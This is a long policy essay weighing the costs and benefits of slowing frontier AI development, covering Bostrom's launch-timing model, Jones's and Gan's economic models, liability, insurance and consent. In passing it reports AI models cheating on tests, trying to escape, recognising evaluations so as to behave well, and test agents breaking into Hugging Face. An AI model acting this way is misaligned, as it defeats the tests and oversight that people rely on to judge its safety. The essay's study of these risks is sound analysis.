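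Minimum shares raise the same problem, and a company could cheat by labeling ordinary research as safety work. Inspectors can check a lag more easily, because they only need to know which model the researchers are using. Amodei's waiting period is a short lag of this kind. Nine months is at least three times as long as the longest wait he proposes and almost twenty times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

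A limit on risk most directly addresses what people care about, but nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The example limit of 1 percent a month is also looser than it sounds. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30 percent.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Waiting periods and lags matter most if AI is speeding up its own development. The best evidence for this is still METR's study of Anthropic, which attributed most of the recent acceleration there to AI. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, points out that METR did not use the better-known public index of capability and that outsiders cannot see METR's data.

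Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has sped up, but they find that each gain takes more research spending than the last. Ramez Naam argues that faster progress will also need exponentially more chips and money, which AI cannot provide just by writing code faster.

METR, Garicano and Imas could all be right, because METR estimated how much AI helps now, while the two economists estimated how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose each generation of models doubles the speed of research. If each new generation takes one and a half times as much work as the last, a generation that took 12 months will be followed by one that takes 9 months and then one that takes less than 7. If each takes two and a half times as much work, the next will take 15 months and the one after that almost 19, even though AI keeps doubling the researchers' speed.

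The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to speed up. He argues that it is like mathematics because in both fields a model can practise thousands of times on problems whose answers people can check. In mathematics, models went from failing at sums to solving famous problems within a few years. His argument seems right for tasks like making a program run faster. But the choice of which question to study is much harder to check, and AI could do most of a laboratory's coding long before it could choose questions well.

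If Naam is right, a waiting period does little good, but a company also loses little when it cannot use its newest model for research. If Patel is right, the company loses much more, but the wait also guards against a greater danger. The uncertainty is therefore a stronger reason for a waiting period than for a pause, which would mean large losses either way.

Smith thinks the debate matters less than people suppose. He argues that if AI can reach a point where its self-improvement runs away, pacing only postpones that point. Halving the rate of progress might move it from 2028 to 2030, and alignment research would still fall behind once progress exploded. He is right about a slowdown that affects all research equally. But Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies are developed, and two extra years could matter a great deal if safety researchers learned enough in them. The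 main unknown in Gan's economic model of pacing is how much they would learn, which nobody has measured.

### An accelerationist's reason to slow down

Rao thinks accelerationists should want pacing because it serves their own goals. His motto that slow AI is smooth and smooth AI is fast adapts a military saying, "slow is smooth, smooth is fast". The saying means that people who hurry make mistakes that take more time to fix than hurrying saved.

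The history of nuclear power, Marc Andreessen's favourite example of the harm caution does, gives some support to the case for a controlled pace. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania helped to turn Americans against nuclear plants, although orders had already been falling. A serious AI accident could turn people against AI in the same way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that hurrying carries a one in five chance of an accident that leads to a five-year ban. The ban would then delay new medicines by a year on average, so a six-month delay that prevented the accident would bring them sooner on average. A six-month delay that only made the accident less likely would also save time on average, if it lowered the chance by more than ten percentage points.

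This argument gives someone who cares only about speed a reason to accept some caution. It won't persuade Verdon, who thinks there is almost no risk of catastrophe, unless he expects smaller accidents to lead to a ban too.

### Audits, promises and the freedom to stop

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, supports most of what Amodei wants from Congress, but he objects that audits and reports change little unless companies face consequences when they fail. The major laboratories already test their models and let outsiders test them. A company could also write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed very little. He says that Anthropic has already written one safety framework for a California law while keeping a separate policy as its real one. Companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their trade secrets.

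Amodei's proposed law would let an agency stop a model's training, which is a serious consequence. The complaint is stronger against Anthropic's voluntary measures, which nobody can enforce, but it also applies to the law until somebody decides what counts as failure. If evaluators found that a model cheated on 2 percent of its tests, for example, the agency would need to know whether that was enough to halt a project worth billions of dollars. Without a standard set in advance, the company's lawyers would have many grounds to contest a halt.

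Mowshowitz also doubts Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He sees no explanation of how the company would find this out or why it would then stop. There is some evidence that AI companies will accept delays. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of its lead, and OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September. But both companies expected to continue afterwards. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, and stopping for good would mean giving up most of the business that investors had just paid for. The promise would be much easier to believe if Anthropic named the findings that would make it stop.

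David Sacks objects that worried laboratories can simply stop. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI show that he is partly right, but they don't show whether stopping achieves anything while rivals carry on. Amodei answers that one company's restraint does not protect anyone from another company's models. Sacks's advice also helps only with worried laboratories. A careless company has the least reason to stop, and its models may be the most dangerous.

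## What a delay costs and what it buys

A government that could make AI companies wait would still have to decide how long. That depends on what people lose during the wait and how much safer AI becomes. Several philosophers and economists have compared the two in simple models. Their results range from launching superintelligence immediately to waiting for decades, mostly because the models differ in a few assumptions.

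### Launching now or never

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today have reason to accept a large risk to build superintelligence. He compares building it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics of AI often compare it to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill her. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

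He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. An impersonal view also counts the possible people who would live only if humanity survives. He assumes that an average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

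If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life. That is more than the 40 years they would have without it as long as x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, they could expect (1 − x) × 60 more years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 33 percent. It would rise to about 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

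These thresholds come from comparing launching now with never launching. They don't show that anyone should launch at a risk of 96 percent, or even 30 percent, because people might be able to wait until the risk is lower. Bostrom's patient would be foolish to accept a 30 percent chance of dying in surgery this week if a better surgeon could operate next month with a 10 percent risk.

### How long to wait

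Bostrom's timing model adds the option of launching later. Let p be the chance that a launch would kill everyone, m the chance per year that a person dies of something else, and k the yearly rate at which safety work reduces p. If people wait one more year, safety work lowers the launch risk by about kp. But each of them has a chance m of dying before the launch, and so of missing the long life that it would have given them with probability 1 − p. Waiting therefore pays while kp is greater than m(1 − p), or in other words while

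p > m/(m + k).

This is a slightly simplified version of Bostrom's formula. It assumes that life after a successful launch is worth so much more than the years of waiting that one can ignore those years.

In an illustration with invented numbers, ordinary mortality is 2.5 percent a year, which matches Bostrom's 40 remaining years. The launch risk is 50 percent today, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to 2.5/12.5, or 20 percent, which takes about 9 years.

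Someone who cares only about extinction would set m to the chance per year that something other than AI wipes out humanity. If that chance is 0.1 percent, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent, which takes about 39 years.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that an average person alive today lives through the launch | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
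| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| In 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

Waiting 9 years is better than launching now on either view. Beyond that, the two views conflict, and people alive today would do worse by waiting 39 years than by launching immediately. Waiting 9 years is best for them, but if they gave up only a tenth of their 64 percent chance, they could wait about 19 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

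The wait also depends on how much life a successful launch would add. In Bostrom's full formula, the threshold is (m − n)/(m + k), where n is the yearly death rate after the launch. If the launch added 1,400 years, n would be so small that it would hardly matter. If it added only 20 years, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell below 7 percent, and the wait in the example would be about 20 years.

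Bostrom's figure for ordinary mortality overstates the deaths during a short delay. A constant annual rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people will die in the next year. That is about three times the 62 million implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is less than 0.8 percent of the population. At 0.8 percent, the wait in the example would be about 19 years. Today's population will die faster as it ages, so a model with realistic ages would give an answer between 9 and 19 years.

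### The people who might never live

Bostrom made a well-known case for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Advanced technology could one day support an enormous number of people, so on the impersonal view every year of delay prevents lives that could have been lived. But extinction would prevent all of them. As Bostrom now summarises the paper, even a very long delay can in theory be best if it lowers existential risk.

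If humanity could flourish for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of that future. No delay that people could realistically arrange would lose anywhere near that many years. The impersonal view still doesn't support waiting forever, because a war or an engineered virus might destroy humanity in the meantime. That is why the wait in the example ends after 39 years.

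*Astronomical Waste* and the 2026 paper are consistent because Bostrom counts the people who might live in the future only in the first. He had also planned to analyse the best launch date on the impersonal view, but put this off to avoid making the 2026 paper even longer.

### Fast and slow safety progress

Bostrom calculated the best wait on the person-affecting view for many combinations of starting risk and rate of safety progress. Launching as soon as possible is usually best when the starting risk is low, and the best wait is typically a single-digit number of years when the risk is higher. Much longer waits are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety work makes fairly slow but useful progress.

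Both very slow and very fast progress on safety favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little in the first case and need not last long in the second. In the example above, if safety work reduced the risk at only 1 percent a year, waiting would be worthwhile only while the risk was above 71 percent, so people facing a 50 percent risk should launch immediately. A rate of 100 percent a year would remove almost two-thirds of the risk in the first year, and the best wait would be about 3 years. The exception is when a launch is almost certain to kill everyone and no amount of work can make it safer, in which case nobody should ever launch.

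Bostrom also varied how much weight people give to distant years. Someone who gives them less weight has less to gain from living for centuries and should usually wait longer. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, the same impatience is a reason to launch sooner.

Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. To account for this, Bostrom tried a version of his model in which each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before. This lengthens the optimal delay, but not dramatically.

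### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far use a constant rate of safety progress. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have built a system that could become a superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. He imagines very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that as the easier problems run out.

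In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to build the system and then pause for between a few months and a few years before fully deploying it. Speeding up development before the pause can also be worthwhile. In one scenario, developers would normally need five years to build the system, but the best time to launch it is after only 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

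The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. Bostrom models a developer who tests the system each time safety work has cut its risk by a fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe fails the test 30 percent of the time. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. With these tests, the developer can tell a terrible system from a tolerable one, but not a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, a difference that could mean hundreds of millions of expected deaths.

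This plan works only if an advanced system is safe to study before its release. In Bostrom's models, AI can kill everyone only when somebody launches it. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which suggests that an unreleased system can also be dangerous. Bostrom accepts that the world may become more dangerous around the time such systems appear, but he treats this mainly as a reason to keep the pause short. If the danger comes from the system that researchers are studying, it is also a reason not to hurry to build it. The plan also requires developers to be able to pause once they have built the system, with rivals only a few months behind.

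Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps forward when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. He thinks a leading company avoids many of these problems if it uses up its lead on extra precautions, because its pause ends when a rival catches up.

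### Bostrom's critics

The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, admires much of Bostrom's work but is alarmed by this paper, partly because its calculation leaves out future generations. He also doubts that people want what the paper assumes they want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He objects, too, that Bostrom never mentions consent.

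Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse. If people object to rushing ahead, Bostrom can say he was only working out where one moral view leads. Bostrom has given roughly this answer to other critics in online discussions. He says the person-affecting view may be part of a better view, though he does not claim it is correct, and he thinks it useful to study the parts one at a time. He adds that governments already do much more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future.

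This is a good defence of the mathematics, since philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold, but it is a weaker defence of the comparison with surgery. When a patient dies on the operating table, her family and everyone else live on, and many people facing death take comfort in that, but human extinction would leave nobody. Someone who cares about this has a reason for caution that Bostrom's calculation of life-years leaves out.

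Bostrom does consider people's concern for others. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That seems plausible for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the wish to have grandchildren one day or the wish for humanity to continue.

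Adding up years of life also ignores who gains them and who loses them, which matters even on a view that counts only existing people. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the 97 percent threshold would permit a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

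Other critics say that Bostrom pays too little attention to other ways of living longer, such as treatments for ageing, or cryonics, which preserves the dead in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He agrees that progress on either would favour a later launch, but points out that few people choose cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. In the paper he says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. This is a reason to put more money into research on ageing, whatever one thinks about superintelligence, because success would greatly reduce the harm done by waiting.

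Häggström distrusts such calculations even when they favour caution. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. Häggström later wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this literally. Read that way, Bostrom's claim would justify almost any sacrifice to make AI safer, and the 2026 paper would often justify haste. To act on either, a government would first have to decide whose lives count, a question no formula can settle.

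### Wealth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to gain wealth rather than longer life. He imagines AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but also has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, though he says he made up the 1 percent.

To compare growth with death, he measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and estimates of what people will pay to avoid danger put a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. A year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10 percent of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, so the AI is worth using. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to life. They should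 stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, a number that describes how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. At a curvature of 1, known as log utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. At 2 or 3, the benefit of extra income shrinks so fast that wellbeing can never rise above a ceiling.

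| Curvature | How long to use the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

A person with log utility would accept a one in three chance that everyone dies in return for becoming 55 times richer, while a person with a utility curvature of 2 would accept only a 4 percent chance. In Jones's units, the second person's wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so she should refuse even infinite wealth if it came with more than a one in seven chance of death. If AI were twice as dangerous, with a 2 percent risk of extinction per year, nobody in the table should use it at all.

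Promises of wealth are therefore a weak argument for risking everyone's lives, unless the value people place on extra wealth falls very slowly as they get richer. Promises of medicine are a much stronger argument, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the way extra wealth does, and a death from cancer is as great a loss as a death caused by AI. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) reports that even a person with a curvature of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 percent if AI halved death rates. Marc Andreessen argues for speed on the grounds of both wealth and medicine, and the medical argument is much the stronger of the two.

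Jones's simple model contains no safety research, so people can avoid the danger by stopping but cannot reduce it by waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to cover pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, which had settled on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the correction, a pause was optimal in some cases. This is a small reason to be wary of any single recommendation from these models.

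### How much to spend on safety

People can also try to reduce the risk by spending money instead of delaying. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year.

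The comparison with Covid-19 makes this seem less strange. Jones calculates that America gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the danger from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large. Gilson (2026) reports for Stanford's business school that the dangers Jones has in mind include someone using AI to create a virus that kills everyone.

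In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on safety is justified, or roughly $300 billion a year in America. He reaches this result without giving any weight to future generations, so someone who accepts Bostrom's person-affecting view can still support a very large safety budget.

The result depends on how much of the risk the spending removes. The $100,000 per person is the value of removing all of it. If the same spending removed only a tenth, the benefit would be worth $10,000 per person, which would justify spending half a percent of GDP a year instead of 5 percent.

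### A year of safety research

Gan includes safety research directly in his model of pacing. He considers the period between an AI system that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, which he defines as people permanently losing control of AI. He takes both figures from the AI Futures Project.

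In one policy he studies, a laboratory spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, makes no progress on capability, and then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so keeping to that path takes an eighth of its computers instead of half, and the other seven-eighths can keep working on safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent.

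Customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all the value of the laboratory's services over the first two years, but 13 percent of it over five years, because services return to normal afterwards. Gan does not convert lives into money, but if the risk at full speed is anywhere near 75 percent, the delay is surely worth it. The delay would be harder to justify if the risk were low, and Gan notes that the median estimate in surveys of AI researchers is only 5 to 10 percent.

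How much safety research reduces risk in the model is also an assumption. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and works backwards to estimate that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later risk, though no experiment supports that figure.

He therefore asks what happens if the fitted figure for the productivity of safety research is too high. The risk of 8 percent already assumes that this research is only 69 percent as productive as the fitted figure, and at the full figure the risk would be 2 percent. But he also wants to guarantee that the monthly risk stays below a fixed limit and that no stage of development comes more than a year late. Without any safety work, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet that limit, so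 researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the fitted productivity, this would take at least 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows, even if the laboratory worked on nothing else. At half that productivity, it would take at least 34 months, so no policy could meet both requirements.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse, because people live alongside dangerous models for longer. In Gan's scenario, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would then raise the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and a long lag on the models used for AI research would raise it by about 17.

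Gan's results also support Bostrom's advice to pause late only under certain conditions. In Gan's main scenario, a year-long pause does the most good at the beginning, because everything researchers learn protects every later model. A later pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings also go out of date. In the version with both effects, the best time to start is about nine months in, but starting then lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points more than starting immediately. Gan's period begins when AI is already very advanced, so he and Bostrom disagree less than these results suggest. But when the best date is uncertain, pausing too early does little harm in Gan's scenario, while pausing too late could leave people living with a very dangerous model.

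### The number nobody has measured

The results of these models depend more on the productivity of safety research than on any other input, and so does how much the moral disagreement matters. In the earlier example, with a starting risk of 50 percent, suppose safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 1 percent a year. Someone who counts only existing people should launch at once, while someone who counts only extinction should wait about 170 years. If the rate is 100 percent a year, the first should wait about 3 years and the second about 6, and they could probably agree on a policy.

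The starting risk matters too, and estimates of it vary widely. Whatever it is, waiting makes a launch safer only if something reduces the risk in the meantime. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces it. Gan considers Amodei's confidence in what researchers can learn from today's models a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator can use.

The safety gained from a delay will be difficult to measure. Researchers can count how often a model cheats or tries to escape in tests, and whether a new method makes this rarer. It is much harder to estimate how much a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent on such a test lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A model might also behave well because it has recognised the test, and Häggström points to growing evidence that current systems are beginning to recognise when they are being tested.

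A first step would be to record what each delay achieves. If Anthropic said in advance which failures it expected its six-week delay to reduce, and let outside evaluators check the results in January, people would have at least one measurement of what such a delay can achieve.

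## Who bears the risk, and who has agreed to it

Even if researchers could measure how much each month of delay improves safety, people would still disagree about whose losses matter most. Each side accuses the other of gambling with other people's lives. Jacob Coxon made this accusation against Anthropic and OpenAI when he resigned, and Marc Andreessen means something similar when he calls deaths from delay a form of murder. Both have a point, because almost everyone could lose something from both haste and delay, though the amounts differ enormously.

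| Group | Possible losses from speed | Possible losses from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The old and gravely ill | The few years they have left | A cure that arrives after their death |
| Children | Nearly a whole lifetime | Little from a short delay, unless they are ill or lose a parent |
| Future people | Any chance of living, if humanity dies out | Very little, if humanity survives |
| Workers in exposed jobs | Wages and careers, with little time to retrain | Better tools and cheaper goods for some years |
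| Poor countries | Harm from systems they had no part in building | Cheap medical, legal and teaching help |
| Investors | Their stake, if an accident ruins the company or leads to a ban | Profits, and perhaps the market if a rival doesn't wait |

Workers and poor countries may lose less from delay than it seems. They would gain mainly from wide use of AI, and they could still use existing models during a pause on training stronger ones.

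Fast adoption can also help one worker and hurt another. According to The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026), an accountant at one of the four largest accounting firms earns $76,000 in New York and $3,000 in Cairo. If AI makes it easier to send the work to Cairo, the accountant there gains from fast adoption and the one in New York loses. The same firms have cut their British graduate intake by up to a third since 2023 while hiring more people in India, Malaysia and the Philippines, though some of this shift might have happened without AI.

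Age divides people even more sharply. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still want different launch dates because they differ in age. In the earlier timing example, the risk of a launch starts at 50 percent and safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year. An 85-year-old has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying in the next year, so by that calculation she should want a launch at once. With death rates typical of a rich country, a 30-year-old should want to wait 20 to 25 years, and a 10-year-old more than 30.

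### Extra weight for the worse off

Bostrom's main calculation gives a year of life the same value whoever receives it. He also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. He thinks this would bring the best launch date forward, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it works, and those who are old or ill cannot wait for the risk to fall.

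In a hypothetical world of two people, a sick woman has a 10 percent chance of dying each year and a healthy man has a 0.1 percent chance. The launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls as before. The best compromise is to launch after about six and a half years if their survival counts equally, and after a little under three years if hers counts twice as much as his.

Bostrom thinks concern for the poor is a further reason for speed. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, because they die earlier. This holds even though they are younger, which might otherwise be a reason to favour waiting.

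Much depends on what makes somebody badly off. Bostrom doubts that people are better off merely because they have already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 20-year-old's claim to it is equal or stronger. If total lifespan is the measure, the worst off in rich countries may be people now about 80, because children can expect to benefit from many more decades of medical progress.

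Bostrom also discusses a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. That view would make it best to wait significantly longer, because the old have already had a full life and the young could still lose theirs. Bostrom rejects it because he suspects that extra years in old age seem worth little only because they now tend to bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

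That is decent evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't answer the complaint of the young. If the launch fails, an 85-year-old loses perhaps six years and a 10-year-old loses about 70. The child therefore risks about twelve times as much for the same reward, and could also wait for a safer launch. So an early launch lets the old gain from a risk that falls mostly on the young.

Concern for the worst off might even favour waiting. Bostrom ranks people by how their lives would go without superintelligence. If a launch failed, though, the worst off would be the youngest children, because they would have had the shortest lives. Someone who judges by how lives actually turn out should therefore give the extra weight to those children.

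Delay would harm children too. About 2 billion children under 15 are alive, and about 6 million die each year, mostly from causes that existing medicine can prevent or treat. Even if superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, waiting a year would save more children than it lost if it lowered the launch risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

### A harm larger than the company

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the usual example. A factory owner can often afford to compensate the neighbours, but an AI company might cause far more damage than it could pay for.

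Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, which is a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Everyone else bears the rest, which is at least $990 billion.

A safety measure that removed this risk would be worth $1 trillion to the world, but the company's shareholders would have no financial reason to spend more than $10 billion on it. They might also approve projects that do more harm than good. If innovators keep only 2 percent of the value they create, as William Nordhaus estimated, the company would keep $12 billion from a project with expected benefits of $600 billion. Its own expected loss would be at most $10 billion, so it would go ahead even though the world would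 be $400 billion worse off on average.

Executives have more at stake than their shares. Extinction would kill them and their families too, which surely makes some of them careful. But an executive who counts only her own family's lives still leaves out almost everyone who would die.

### Courts, insurers and auditors

Tort law makes people who wrongfully harm others pay for the damage. This works fairly well for accidents that a company can afford. A $1 trillion company can pay for a $10 billion accident in full, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it good reason to prevent one. The threat weakens once the damage exceeds what the company owns, and it disappears if humanity dies out, because nobody would be left to sue.

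Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company ran. Suppose that, in the example, such a near miss has a 10 percent chance of happening. To make the company face the missing $990 billion, a court would have to award $9.9 trillion after the near miss, nearly ten times what the company is worth, but it could collect at most $1 trillion. That would raise the company's expected loss by up to $100 billion, to about 11 percent of the expected harm instead of 1 percent. This is a big improvement, but it depends on a near miss happening before the catastrophe.

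If AI companies had to buy insurance, their insurers would have reason to inspect them and charge more for dangerous work. American nuclear power has used a system of this kind since 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all of them must contribute to a common fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the operators' liability. That would cover less than 0.02 percent of a $100 trillion harm. But the nuclear system does give operators a financial reason to care about one another's safety, and a similar system could do the same for AI companies.

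Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A government could insure AI companies instead, but then the public would bear the loss again.

Audits seem better suited to the largest harms because they happen beforehand and don't depend on what a company can pay afterwards. Gallup found that majorities of Americans favour independent expert testing of AI. Somebody, such as the agency Amodei proposes, still needs the power to stop a model that fails. It also matters who pays the auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose products they rated, and gave top ratings to many products that later failed.

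Existing law does little about catastrophic harm. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposal to make lawsuits over AI easier, because it saw no prospect of agreement. But a revised European directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes producers pay for certain harms caused by defects, even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

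Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 took opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. In June Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals use their tools, provided the developers publish information about their models. In September Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one that would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. Congress passed neither that year. The Frontier Act, still before Congress, relies on inspection rather than lawsuits.

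States have gone further, but mainly by requiring companies to disclose information. A September 2025 California law requires frontier companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. If a company already expects to lose $10 billion from the risk it runs, a $1 million fine raises that expected loss by only 0.01%.

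The courts have so far dealt with harm to individuals. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and treated its app as a product for the purpose of her claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

### The argument from consent

Even if courts could make AI companies pay for all the harm they cause, many people would still object that a company has no right to risk their lives. The simplest version of this argument has three premises: nobody may impose a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, frontier AI imposes such a risk on everyone, and most people have not agreed. It follows that nobody may build frontier AI.

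Coxon's resignation brought a similar complaint to a huge audience. He announced it on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In his opening post, reproduced in Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes him as predicting systems that could "hack anything" and gain real power and resources.

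He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right about his colleagues, the complaint becomes more serious, because going ahead despite a known danger is reckless rather than merely careless.

Coxon told Axios that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he was two months short. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as hype to raise the company's value, the motive Michael Burry saw in Amodei's call for pacing. It is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, though it doesn't show that he is right about the danger.

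The first premise of the simple argument is too broad. Drivers impose a small risk of death on pedestrians who have not agreed to it, so the premise would forbid driving and most of ordinary life.

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that people have a right not to have others put them at risk. He allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk. Driving can meet this condition, because a pedestrian benefits from ambulances and deliveries and may impose the same sort of risk on others when she drives.

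Frontier AI meets Hansson's test much less clearly. A few companies create the risk, and a farmer in Malawi can't impose a comparable risk on them. He has no share in their profits or say in their plans. If the new medicines reached him cheaply and the danger were small, the arrangement might still work to his advantage. Hansson's test therefore doesn't rule out frontier AI, but the companies would have to show that they will share the benefits and that the risk is worth it for the people who bear it.

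### Whose complaint is stronger

Under contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by someone. To apply this test, one compares the complaints that individuals would have and looks for the strongest, rather than adding up everyone's gains and losses.

Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before or after the outcome of a risk is known. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a disability. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection, and otherwise fail. The second vaccine may be better for every child beforehand, but about 1,000 children would then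 die, and they would have a much stronger complaint than anyone left with a disability. Frick argues for comparing complaints beforehand.

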